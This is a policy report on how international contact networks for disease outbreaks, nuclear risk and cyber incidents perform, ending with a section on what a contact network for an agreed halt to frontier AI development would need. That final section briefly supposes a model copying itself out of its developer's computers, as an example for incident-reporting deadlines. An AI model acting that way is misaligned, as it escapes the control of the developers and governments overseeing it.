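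According to the same press release, the amendments would bind the United States unless it rejected them, regardless of its withdrawal from WHO. That makes sense only if the country remains a party to the regulations after leaving the organisation. KFF, an American health policy research group, notes in *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* that the United States had joined earlier versions through an executive agreement. On this view, the 2005 text still binds the United States, including the duty to keep a focal point, and only the requirement for a new National IHR Authority does not apply.

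HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced the end of US membership on 22 January 2026. It is unclear what has happened to the American focal point since then. Healthcare Digital's *How Will Trump's WHO Departure Affect the US' Healthcare?* quotes the secretaries of state and health as limiting future dealings with WHO to completing the withdrawal and protecting Americans' health and safety. Taking a call about a new influenza virus would easily count as protecting Americans' health, if the government wanted it to. But a government that treats each contact as an exception is likely to add clearance steps, which could leave the focal point able to answer calls but not allowed to share information.

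The United States also loses information by leaving the World Health Organization. According to the news report *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Exit From World Health Organization*, American officials acknowledged that losing access to international health data was an unresolved issue. They planned to rely on data-sharing agreements with individual countries but gave few details. The United States would then need a separate channel to each country, which a central secretariat spares its members. The agreements would also be weakest with countries where relations are poor, and a new disease could easily start in one of them.

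PAHO may offer American officials a way to stay in contact without dealing directly with WHO headquarters in Geneva. It is a separate organisation with its own members, older than WHO, and its Washington office is the contact point through which focal points in the Americas deal with WHO. That route is now in doubt too. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reported in September that the US government had proposed to end its funding for PAHO.

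## 2009 to 2026: Health focal points in real outbreaks

PAHO handled the first messages about the 2009 pandemic, the first under the new health regulations. The regulations were then less than two years old, and PAHO's tests of its focal points had given mixed results. According to PAHO's *Progress Report on Technical Matters* (2009), 29 of 33 countries responded when its staff phoned, but only nine answered an email within 48 hours. PAHO attributed the gaps in round-the-clock cover to short staffing, high turnover and restrictions on international calls, which can keep an officer from returning a call from Washington.

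### Mexico and California, 2009

In February and early March 2009, Mexico's surveillance service detected small outbreaks of flu-like illness around the country. Officials took them for the end of the usual flu season, although there was much more illness than the year before. In mid-March they told health services to watch respiratory disease more closely. By 6 April, La Gloria, a pig-farming village of about 2,600 people, had 444 cases. Local media blamed pollution from the farms, and PAHO staff who monitor the press noticed the reports. This account is from an expert review of the pandemic, WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2017).

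Around 12 April PAHO asked Mexico's focal point about the outbreak in La Gloria. The focal point confirmed the outbreak, reported that it might be an international emergency under the Annex 2 test, and said it had no evidence of a link with pig farming. Mexico gave the same information to Canada and the United States. Days later PAHO asked about a death in Oaxaca that the press had wrongly attributed to SARS, and the focal point again answered promptly.

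PAHO's questions confirmed press reports and, by PAHO's account, also helped Mexican officials to alert their own surveillance system, which soon found a severe outbreak in and around Mexico City. The officials then sent more than 50 samples to a laboratory in Winnipeg. PAHO has an interest in this version, since it asked the questions, but it seems plausible because Mexico issued a second national alert on 17 April, less than a week after the exchange over La Gloria.

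Meanwhile, two children in neighbouring counties of southern California had fallen ill with influenza at the end of March. Both recovered, but nobody could identify the type of virus, so their samples went to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In mid-April the CDC found a new subtype that appeared to come from pigs, and the US focal point reported it to WHO. States must always notify WHO of human influenza caused by a new subtype, so American officials did not have to judge whether two recovered children were a serious matter. Mexican officials did have to judge how serious their outbreak was, because they had far more illness but no identified virus.

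On 23 April Canadian and American laboratories found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were identical. Two days later WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern, the first under the regulations.

The main delay in Mexico was in recognising a new disease. More than six weeks passed between the first cases and the laboratory result, while the exchanges between PAHO and the focal point took days. The focal point was reachable, authorised to answer and willing to do so, but it was not an early source, because PAHO had already read about La Gloria in the press.

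### Bans on pork and flights

Within days of the laboratory result, some governments cancelled flights to Mexico and others halted trade. On 27 April the Director-General recommended that countries keep their borders open, since the virus had already spread too far to contain, but Mexico still lost flights and pork exports.

WHO later asked governments what they had done, and 56 replied. Half had advised their citizens against travelling to affected countries, for a median of five weeks. Six had restricted animals or goods from those countries, and two had refused entry to people. These small numbers are a poor measure of the cost to Mexico, because a ban by one large buyer of pork does more harm than bans by ten countries that buy none.

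Under article 43 of the regulations, a state that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade must tell WHO and give a public health reason. WHO's reviewers found that apparently no state had done so unprompted in 2009, and that some gave no reason even when WHO asked. No country made a formal complaint. The airline association IATA thought the rules were at fault and wanted them amended. The reviewers preferred stricter enforcement of the existing article. They suggested that WHO use its website for focal points to list the states that had imposed extra measures, their reasons, and the date of any unanswered WHO request.

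Mexico had met its duties and suffered for it, while the states that ignored article 43 faced no penalty. Any health minister who followed the news that spring could conclude that meeting those duties might harm their own country, even though the governments that cancelled flights probably meant to protect their own people rather than punish Mexico.

Critics also accused WHO of declaring the emergency too early and overreacting to a mild disease. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) suggests that this criticism may have contributed to the delay in 2014, when WHO declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an emergency long after it had become a major crisis. The suggestion is hard to test because it concerns motives. If it is right, fear of the consequences of a warning can delay WHO's secretariat as well as national governments, and even diligent duty officers in West Africa could not have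 prevented the secretariat's delay.

### Wuhan, 2019 to 2020

COVID-19 is the best-documented test of the health network. The table combines WHO's timeline of its own actions (2020) with *COVID-19* (2023), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group that reviewed the international response.

| Date | In China | At WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December | Doctors send a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory | |
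| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices | |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases | Learns of the outbreak from public sources |
| 1 January | | Asks the Chinese authorities for information |
| 2 January | Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome | Repeats the request in a letter to the National Health Commission |
| 3 January | Officials brief WHO on 44 cases | Requests verification under article 10 |
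| 5 January | | Alerts all governments through its restricted website |
| 11 January | The genome becomes public | |
| 20 January | Experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people | |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down | Emergency committee splits evenly |
| 30 January | | Director-General declares an emergency |

WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December. The hospital notices had leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them that morning. Taiwan's disease control centre saw the coverage and emailed WHO through the regulations' reporting system to ask for more information. A machine translation of the article appeared on ProMED, a website on emerging diseases, where WHO's screening software found it. That afternoon WHO's office in China noticed the Wuhan commission's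 public bulletin and told the regional office in Manila.

None of the three routes ran through China's focal point. One began with an official announcement, but WHO had to find that announcement for itself. The South China Morning Post reported that WHO published its first timeline in April 2020 partly to answer criticism of its early response. The replacement timeline, published in June, showed that WHO's own country office had picked up the news.

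### Which message started the clock

Whether China answered within the 24 hours that article 10 allows depends on which request counts. WHO's timeline lists requests on 1 and 2 January and information from Chinese officials on 3 January, so the answer took about two days. In the panel's chronology, the message of 1 January was a formal request for further information and the article 10 request came only on 3 January, which would mean China answered the same day. The Congressional Research Service reports that WHO's headquarters told its China office to seek verification as early as 31 December, which would make the response time three days.

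Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies director, told reporters that countries have 24 to 48 hours to verify an event and that China had contacted WHO immediately when asked for verification. Article 10 allows less time than the range he gave.

A general request for information is more polite than one that cites article 10, and WHO may have expected it to produce a quicker or fuller answer. But a general request also lets a government argue that its 24-hour deadline has not started. If the panel's dates are right, WHO did not use its main legal tool until three days after it learned of the outbreak.

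China also had a duty to report without being asked, because dozens of cases of pneumonia with no known cause were serious and unusual, which is enough under Annex 2. The regulations give national officials 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. The national authorities presumably knew of the outbreak by 31 December at the latest. Counting from then, the 72 hours ended on 3 January, the day of the briefing. China could therefore argue that it had met both time limits, although it gave WHO nothing until three days after the story appeared in the press.

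That argument would be weaker if national officials had known earlier, or if the briefing did not count as a notification. Even so, it explains why the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response blamed the rules as well as the people. Its companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), called some of the requirements to share information too vague.

### What an officer could have changed

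If China's focal point had acted as quickly as the rules could reasonably require, its duty officer would have seen the Wuhan notices on 30 or 31 December, phoned WHO's regional office in Manila and sent whatever information the city's health commission had. WHO would have gained about three days.

Three days matter in a fast epidemic. China had reported 44 cases by 3 January and 830 by 23 January, though the panel's companion report puts the later figure at 581. With either figure, reported cases doubled about every five days. If infections grew at that pace, and if every later step had also come three days sooner, about a third fewer people would have been infected by each step. This is a generous estimate of what a focal point could achieve, because the later steps did not depend on the focal point.

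The longer delays were in sharing what officials knew about the virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had almost the whole genome on 2 January. A Shanghai centre submitted a complete sequence to the public database GenBank on 5 January, but other countries could not read it until 11 January. Laboratories abroad needed the sequence to design tests. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, found that China held back the genome for more than a week and that WHO officials were considerably frustrated by the lack of information. At the time, WHO was publicly praising China for its speed and openness.

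WHO's praise may have been tactical. WHO had no right to enter China or to compel an answer, so its staff depended on the goodwill of the officials who were withholding the data. But in giving this praise, WHO also signalled to other governments that the information they were receiving was complete. On 14 January WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of spread between people, although it told a press briefing the same day that limited spread was possible. WHO received a fuller list of cases on 16 January, and its first team visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January.

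The published chronologies do not show who made each of these decisions. It was very probably not a focal point's duty officer, since a national government is unlikely to leave the release of a new virus's genome to whoever is on shift. The problem was therefore a lack of authority or willingness at a higher level. People lower down also faced pressure. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan eye doctor, discussed the cases with colleagues in an online chat on 30 December, and police reprimanded him for it on 3 January, the day Chinese officials briefed WHO.

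Detection, by contrast, worked fairly well. The panel praised the Wuhan clinicians who noticed the unusual pneumonias, sent samples for sequencing and alerted the local health authorities.

### After the message arrived

WHO also took time to alert governments. It told a network of partner agencies on 2 January, received information from China on the 3rd, and alerted all governments on the 5th. The IAEA suggests passing on a nuclear notification within two hours, though a reactor operator can usually say more definitely what has happened than a doctor facing an unknown infection.

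On 22 and 23 January WHO's emergency committee could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Several members thought they had too little information to choose between declaring one and not, and the regulations offered no intermediate level. The 2024 amendments added a higher level but still no intermediate one. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared an emergency.

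Most governments then did little. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" because many countries waited to act until March, when cases were widespread or hospitals were filling. It thought that some had not understood the threat and that waiting had seemed cheaper. Saving three days at the focal point would have helped far less if governments had still waited to act.

The panel also described two systems running at different speeds. Software and news sites spread word of the Wuhan outbreak within a day, while confidentiality rules, verification and the threshold for declaring an emergency slowed the official process. The panel wanted WHO to treat a new respiratory infection as contagious until evidence showed otherwise. That would let WHO act sooner but would also produce more false alarms, and WHO had already been criticized for raising an alarm in 2009 that people later judged excessive.

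### Delays across many outbreaks

Two pandemics are a poor sample, and both began in large countries with well-staffed health ministries. Figures covering many events are scarcer and less dramatic.

PAHO has counted how often focal points were the first to tell it about an event in the Americas:

| Period | Events | First reported by a focal point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 78 | 8 | 10% |
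| 2008 | 56 | 16 | about 28% |
| Year to July 2024 | 169 | 104 | 62% |

This is a large improvement, though part of the initial gain is an artefact because the regulations took effect only in June 2007. PAHO may also have changed what it counts as an event. In the first two years, PAHO learned of more than half of the events through its own monitoring. By 2024, focal points in the region were the first source for more than half.

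*Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein et al., 2000) covers WHO's attempts to check outbreak reports between July 1997 and July 1999, when answering WHO was voluntary. Governments and other contacts confirmed most reports within a few days and important ones usually within 48 hours. WHO never reached a conclusion in seven cases. In January 2020, China answered two days after WHO's first request, which was about normal for the 1990s.

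In Africa, the time to outbreak detection seems to have fallen from 2017 to 2019, while the time to notification rose. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports this trend from data on 296 outbreaks, of which 184 had usable dates for detection and 232 for notification. The explanations it offers for the overall pattern include more support from WHO and donors.

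One reading is that surveillance improved but clearance did not, so officials found outbreaks sooner and then delayed reporting them. But earlier detection can also lengthen the time from detection to notification harmlessly. Suppose health workers used to detect an outbreak on day 12 and report it on day 14, once a laboratory had confirmed it. If better surveillance finds such an outbreak on day 5 and the laboratory still needs until day 14, the time from detection to notification rises from two days to nine, although WHO hears no later than before. Dates of laboratory confirmation would help to distinguish this effect from reluctance to report.

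Delays also build up inside countries, before a focal point has anything to send. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, written before the regulations took effect, predicted that local and regional health offices would affect speed more than the final step from the capital to WHO. *Data quality and timeliness of outbreak reporting system among countries*, a study of the Greater Mekong region in south-east Asia from 2010 to 2015, found that delays in Cambodia varied by disease. Officials there reported, responded to and communicated outbreaks of diarrhoea and food poisoning in about a day on average, and measles within two. For H5N1 bird flu, the averages ranged from two to 11 days and did not improve significantly over the period.

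H5N1 was not the fastest, even though it was the disease that Cambodia had to notify to WHO whatever its severity. The need for specialised laboratory tests and the threat to poultry sales may have contributed to this, but the Cambodian figures cannot show how much each did.

### Punishment or a dead telephone

Better phones and duty rotas are the wrong remedy if governments report late because others punish them for reporting. The 2009 influenza and COVID-19 pandemics give this explanation some support. Mexico reported openly in 2009 and lost trade. China was in contact with WHO throughout January 2020 but held back the most important information. Unanswered calls did not cause the delay in either pandemic. In the 2019 survey of focal points, a third of respondents said damage to tourism or trade affected timely notification.

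The same survey is also the main evidence for the opposing view, because Wilson and colleagues found no sign of intentional non-compliance. But when a minister delays approval for fear of a travel ban, the officer may see only the delay and report it as a lack of authority. The events in China weeks later do not contradict what focal points told the researchers, since focal points probably did not make the important decisions there.

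PAHO's figures count against a strong version of the claim that the bans of 2009 taught governments in the Americas to keep quiet, because the share of events that focal points reported first more than doubled. Fear of punishment clearly does not stop routine reporting. But most of those events were probably minor and carried little risk of a ban, so the figures do not show what a government would do about another outbreak like the one in La Gloria.

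Late detection is the other rival explanation, and it fits Mexico better than fear does, because officials there had no identified virus to conceal. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study plan, treats timely reporting as dependent on both the capacity to detect an outbreak and the willingness to report it abroad. Detection comes first, because a government cannot be reluctant to report an outbreak it has not noticed. As surveillance improves, reluctance should account for a growing share of the remaining delay.

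Reachability probably matters most in countries that case studies rarely cover. In PAHO's early tests, 24 of 33 countries failed to answer an email within two days, and any of them could have missed a real question the same way. A small state with one overworked duty officer may lose a week without anyone choosing to delay.

A government that is reachable and knows what it has found still has little incentive to report it. Devex noted that the regulations carry no penalty for failing to report. Suppose that an honest report would bring travel bans costing a country $100 million, and that a concealed outbreak has a 90% chance of being discovered and bringing the same bans. Concealment then costs $90 million on average, $10 million less than reporting. Software that scans the world's press can raise the chance of discovery towards 100%, but even at 100% the two choices would cost the same.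 Reporting can be cheaper if discovery costs more than a voluntary report, for example because trading partners keep their bans in place for longer. If discovery cost $150 million, concealment with a 90% chance of discovery would cost $135 million on average.

Reporting an outbreak can also bring considerable benefits. A government that hides one forgoes foreign help, and more of its own people may die. PAHO supported local control in 16 of the first 24 events that focal points reported to it under the regulations. Mexico accepted PAHO's offer of technical support while still answering questions, and an international team was working there before WHO declared the emergency.

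In November 2020 the chair of the committee reviewing the regulations told the World Health Assembly that some countries' reluctance to report early needed further study, along with possible incentives (WHO, 2020). Simply forbidding travel bans would be difficult to defend, because the panel on COVID-19 found that countries which acted early fared much better than those that waited, and some of them began by screening travellers. But a cancelled flight that protects a neighbouring country can also punish the country that reported the outbreak. Compensating the reporting country for its losses would let neighbours take precautions without discouraging reporting so much, but the money would have to be set aside before anyone knew which country would claim it.

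## 1963 to 2026: Hotlines and cyber contact directories between rival states

Nearly every state belongs to the nuclear and health networks, which pass messages through a secretariat in Vienna or Geneva. Rival governments have also set up direct channels to each other to handle a somewhat different kind of danger. Unlike a radioactive cloud, which is dangerous whatever anyone believes about it, a missile test or a computer intrusion may be dangerous mainly because the other side takes it for the start of an attack. These channels therefore have to work between people who suspect each other of lying.

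### Moscow and Washington

The best known hotline between rival states is the one that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a direct teleprinter link between the two leaderships, although films usually show a red telephone. Written messages give translators time and leave a record of what each side said. But a line for leaders is of little use for routine news, because using it signals a crisis.

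In 1983 a working group under the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner issued an interim report urging the United States and the Soviet Union to open centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). The centres would voluntarily exchange information on actions that the other side could misread, stay in contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism, and discuss doctrines and forces. In 1987 the two governments agreed that each would open a centre in its own capital.

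The American centre's main work was narrower than the senators had planned. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), it exchanged the information that arms control treaties and security agreements required, by then with more than 55 governments. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staffed it 24 hours a day, every day of the year.

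Most of its messages from Russia came under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and covered matters such as the status and location of missiles and launchers. Time reported that Russia sent more than 1,000 messages a year. The treaty specified what the notices had to cover, so the officer on shift did not have to judge whether an event was serious or find a minister to approve an admission. A health focal point's duty officer often has to do both.

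Heavy traffic also tests the line. If about three messages arrive every day, a broken link or an unstaffed desk will become obvious within a day or so, whereas the IAEA may go months between tests of its contact points.

### What survived the suspension of New START

Russia suspended New START at the end of February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed each side eighteen on-site inspections a year, according to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), but even before the suspension the United States had been unable to resume its inspections in Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* noted that the notifications and twice-yearly data exchanges had continued until the suspension.

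The daily notices from Moscow then stopped. On 1 June the United States stopped sending its own notices on the status and location of missiles and launchers, citing Russia's halt, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023). It said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches, according to Al Jazeera's *US cuts data sharing with Russia under New START nuclear deal*. Russia still sent occasional launch notices and kept its centre staffed. A State Department official told Time that day-to-day communications had "continued unabated", which presumably meant contact between the two centres, since the treaty notices had ended. New START has since expired, according to NTI's nuclear policy blog *Risky Business* (2026).

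The two kinds of notice probably fared differently because they benefit different countries. A notice of where a missile is based mostly helps the country that receives it. The sender gives up some secrecy and gains only the other side's notices in return, so once Russia stopped sending them, the United States had little reason to continue. A launch notice also protects the sender, because the other side could mistake an unannounced missile on radar for an attack and retaliate. Each government therefore has a reason to announce its launches even if the other does not.

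In the health network, by contrast, reporting can hurt the sender. Mexico's 2009 report helped other countries, but Mexico lost flights and pork exports as a result. Anyone designing a duty to notify could usefully ask whether a government would still want to send notices if it received none in return. But one episode between two governments is weak evidence for a general rule, and low cost may explain part of the result, since keeping a few officers on shift costs almost nothing compared with the weapons they report on.

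### The call China declined

On 4 February 2023 an American F-22 fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The United States called it a surveillance balloon, and China said it was a civilian weather balloon. Immediately afterwards the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe.

China received the request and refused it, so this case differs from the IAEA tests that received no reply. The Pentagon said in a statement that China had "declined our request", the South China Morning Post reported, and its press secretary repeated this on 8 February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Chinese defence ministry agreed, and its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

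The ministry said openly that it was unwilling, so better equipment or a longer duty rota would have changed nothing.

The rank of the person being called probably made refusal more likely. A duty officer can acknowledge a message without anyone reading it as a concession, but for a defence minister, taking a call from the country that has just shot down one of his country's aircraft is a political act, and declining it is an easy way to protest. The Pentagon also asked after the shot, when talking could not have changed the outcome, so China gave up little by refusing, at least on the day. A call before the shot would have been harder to refuse.

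High-level military contacts remained poor for months, until Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in November 2023 to restore them. A standing office might have handled the matter routinely.

### A police network that answers

The contact network under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, has the best test results of the networks in this section and requires the least of the person who answers. *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022), by Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, explains that the drafters wanted something faster than ordinary police cooperation because a suspect can delete evidence in another country with a few keystrokes. Article 35 requires each party to keep a contact point available at all hours, so every state that joins the treaty also joins the network.

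Suppose police in Portugal learn on a Saturday night that a suspect in an attack on a hospital used an email account hosted in Chile. The Portuguese contact point sends its Chilean counterpart a request to preserve the data. The Council of Europe, which supports the network, provides a template for such requests. The Chilean officer has the email company keep a copy but hands nothing over that night. Weeks or months later, Portuguese prosecutors ask for the contents through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure between the two countries' justice authorities. Because the evidence still exists, a judge or ministry can consider the sensitive question of disclosure then.

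This division of the work suits the people on duty, because most contact points are police bodies. Police units are used to urgent requests at night, and many can act on them without asking another ministry. By November 2025, 81 parties had contact points, up from 71 in June 2024. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) lists 68 police bodies and 19 prosecution services among them, with a few in security services, justice ministries and cybersecurity agencies.

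The Council of Europe tests the network with a "ping", a message sent only to get a reply. Sixty-eight countries eventually replied in each of the two tests reported in Council of Europe (2023) and the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2024).

| Replied within | 7 June 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
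| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| 48 hours | 65 | 68 |
| 6 days | 68 | 68 |

In 2024 the last reply came within 30 hours, compared with up to six days the year before. The fastest replies did not improve, and 30 of the 68 countries still took more than an hour, which is a long time if a suspect is already deleting files. The first test prompted a remark that not all contact points were "equally active".

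Even so, about 90% answered within a day, and the nuclear network does much worse in its tests. Membership probably explains some of the gap, because states chose to join a treaty that imposes real obligations, and those that wanted no contact with foreign police could stay out. Contact points also handle real requests, so officers recognise the network's messages and may later need help from the same colleague.

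The same selection limits what these results show about rivals. Neither Russia nor China is on the membership list in the Council of Europe's *24/7 Network*. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought wars with each other, are both on it, but the test shows only that each replied to the Council of Europe, not whether an officer in Baku would freeze an account at the request of one in Yerevan.

### The United Nations directory

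In 2024 the United Nations (UN) opened a contact directory that includes states hostile to one another. It covers security incidents involving information and communications technology, such as an attack on a power grid that appears to come from another country.

Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces the idea of a cyber contact directory to a 2013 report by a UN group of government experts. States agreed to create the directory in 2022, on an initiative that Russia claims as its own. Some states worried about cost, overlap with regional directories and sovereignty, so states made the directory voluntary and built it step by step. Each state can name a diplomatic contact, who speaks for the government, and a technical contact, who can look into an incident.

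The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. It had 112 by December and 125 by July 2026, about 65% of the UN's 193 members. Growth slowed after December 2024, probably because most states that found it easy to nominate someone had already done so.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which manages the list, has to ping every contact twice a year. It emails them without announcing the date and gives them 48 hours to reply, although Dominioni puts the limit at 24. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, compared existing contact networks and found that only a few secretariats ran such tests.

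An official from the office gave the results of the test of 10 December 2024 to a UN meeting, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), from a site that follows digital diplomacy, has the transcript. Of 281 contacts, 179 (64%) replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply. That leaves 13 unaccounted for. By state, the picture was:

- in 46 states, every contact replied;
- in 46 states, some contacts replied;
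- in 20 states, no contact replied.

At least one contact replied in 82% of the states, but all contacts replied in only 41%. The IAEA gives a single percentage for its own network, which does not show this difference. Non-replies also seem to cluster by country. If every state had two or three contacts, each equally likely to reply, one would expect no reply at all from six to ten states, depending on whether late replies count, but 20 states were completely silent. Some of the excess may come from states that had named only one contact.

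Some contacts may not have replied because the test landed in their junk mail. The official asked states to save the office's email address to prevent this. A message about a real attack could also end up in junk mail if it came from a foreign official whom the recipient had never written to. When contacts do not reply, the office writes to their states' UN missions and stresses that this is not a reprimand.

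In March 2025 the UN ran the directory's first simulation in four three-hour online sessions, timed so that officials in Asia and the Pacific did not have to join at night. Participants played diplomatic or technical contacts during an invented incident and had to find each other and exchange information. The exercise tested more than a ping does, because participants had to decide what to ask and what to disclose. But its date was fixed, it was only in English for lack of money, and participants were not responding to a real attack.

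### Asking an adversary

The directory is hardest to use when a government that suspects an attack needs to question the government it suspects. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript, Russia's delegate told a UN meeting in July 2026 that some capitals ignored Russian requests for political reasons, especially those that accuse other states of cyberattacks. The delegate also complained of "dead contacts" and of nominees who had no authority to cooperate or were not always available.

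Russia has an interest in this account, because it denies many of the attacks that Western governments attribute to it. It had also made a similar complaint earlier. In June 2021, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* from the Russian think tank PIR Center, President Putin said that Russia had answered all American requests about cyber incidents in depth, while the United States had ignored Russia's. There is no public log of requests and replies to check either claim against.

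Western governments have reasons to be wary of such requests even if they have nothing to hide. A detailed answer could reveal how they detect intrusions, and a state could send a request mainly to announce later that nobody replied. Germany and France warned in February 2025 that states might misuse the directory, Digital Watch reported. In July 2026 Australia said that states should not use it to overwhelm contact points or create unreasonable expectations of a reply. A state that sends a request through the directory has no right to an answer, whereas WHO has a right to one within 24 hours.

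A secretariat could screen out frivolous questions, as WHO does when it decides which rumours to put to a government. The disarmament office maintains and tests the list, but states send requests directly to each other. During the negotiations, some states objected to adding dispute settlement, or to using the directory for political judgements of other states' conduct. A UN office that chose which accusations to forward would have come close to making such judgements.

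States with good relations may not need the directory much. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes it as a means of contact for states without an existing direct channel. When hackers attacked Tonga's health system in 2025, help came through established relationships with partners, according to Tonga's delegate. That leaves the directory mostly for states that do not know each other or are rivals. It might protect rivals from a serious misunderstanding, but they are also the least likely to answer.

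Small states face the more practical difficulty of staffing several networks at once. Vanuatu told the same meeting that one small group of officials often handles its work on the UN directory, its links between computer emergency teams, regional arrangements and the round-the-clock network of a separate UN cybercrime convention. Each new network adds tests and passwords, and an official busy with a drill on one may miss an urgent message on another.

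The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that replaced the temporary working group, is now responsible for further work on the directory. Governments agreed in 2025 that regular pings and simulations should continue, but they have not yet agreed on a standard form for requests. Russia wants one with precise technical data for technical contacts, and Thailand wants senders to be able to indicate urgency and confidentiality. Côte d'Ivoire warned that a form should not cause delays. Global Partners Digital (2026), an internet policy organisation, noted that the forum decides by consensus and that progress would slow if states took this to mean unanimity. The forum's thematic groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

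### How the designs compare

| | Risk reduction centres | Budapest network | UN directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The United States and Russia; the American centre also serves other governments | 81 parties, without Russia or China | 125 states, including Russia |
| Testing | Constant traffic until 2023 | Pings; most replies within a day | Pings every six months; 64% replied in time |
| Person who answers | Duty officer passing on agreed information | Usually police, who can have data preserved | A diplomat or a technician, with varying authority |
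| Use under hostility | Most notices stopped; launch notices and staffing continued | Little evidence | Russia says some states ignore it |

In the table, the Council of Europe's response rate counts countries, while the UN's 64% counts individual contacts. At least one contact replied in 82% of the states in the UN directory, compared with all 68 countries within 30 hours in the Budapest network. The gap is therefore smaller than it looks in the table, and the UN network was seven months old at the time of the test.

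Across these cases, narrow messages between fairly junior people seem to survive bad relations better than conversations between senior ones. Officers in Moscow and Washington went on exchanging launch notices while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, but China's defence minister would not speak to his American counterpart during the dispute over a Chinese balloon. The comparison is loose, since Russia and the United States had 35 years of practice with their centres and far more nuclear weapons to worry about.

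Narrow channels also have limits. A duty officer can give notice of a scheduled missile launch because the two governments agreed long ago what such a notice means. The same officer could not have explained why an unexpected balloon was over South Carolina or promised that another would not follow. That requires someone with real authority who is willing to take the call.

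## 2023 to 2026: What a contact network for an AI halt would need

An AI halt is an agreed stop, by several states at once, to specified frontier AI training or development. Frontier models are the most capable of the day, and companies train them for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. To stop that work quickly, each state would need an office that answers calls at night, as a nuclear warning point should. It would also need an official with the power to make a company stop its computers, a power that the nuclear and health networks do not require anyone on shift to have.

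### Who would answer today

Most of the AI bodies that governments have created deal with testing. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and several of them set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that examine new models. The institutes' international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run joint tests, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led from Beijing and Cambridge. Staff can schedule that work during office hours, and no public rule requires anyone in the network to answer calls at night. The British and American institutes began without the power to give companies orders, and China was not among the network's founders.

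The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is stronger. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model on the European market or have it withdrawn. But the company could still train its next model in Texas. The reporting deadlines are also long. A voluntary code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If a model copied itself out of its developer's computers, the developer would have five days to report it.

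California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, allows 72 hours. Both states can fine companies that fail to report. Neither law lets the office that receives a report stop a training run, and neither sets up a channel for notifying foreign governments.

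China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI risks alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Chinese authorities would probably have little trouble making a domestic company stop at any hour. But the plan is domestic and gives foreign officials no one to call.

The nearest thing to an international contact point for AI is a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up when President Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a channel "for SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council describing one "for AI incidents". The terms differ because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave no detail on how the channel would work.

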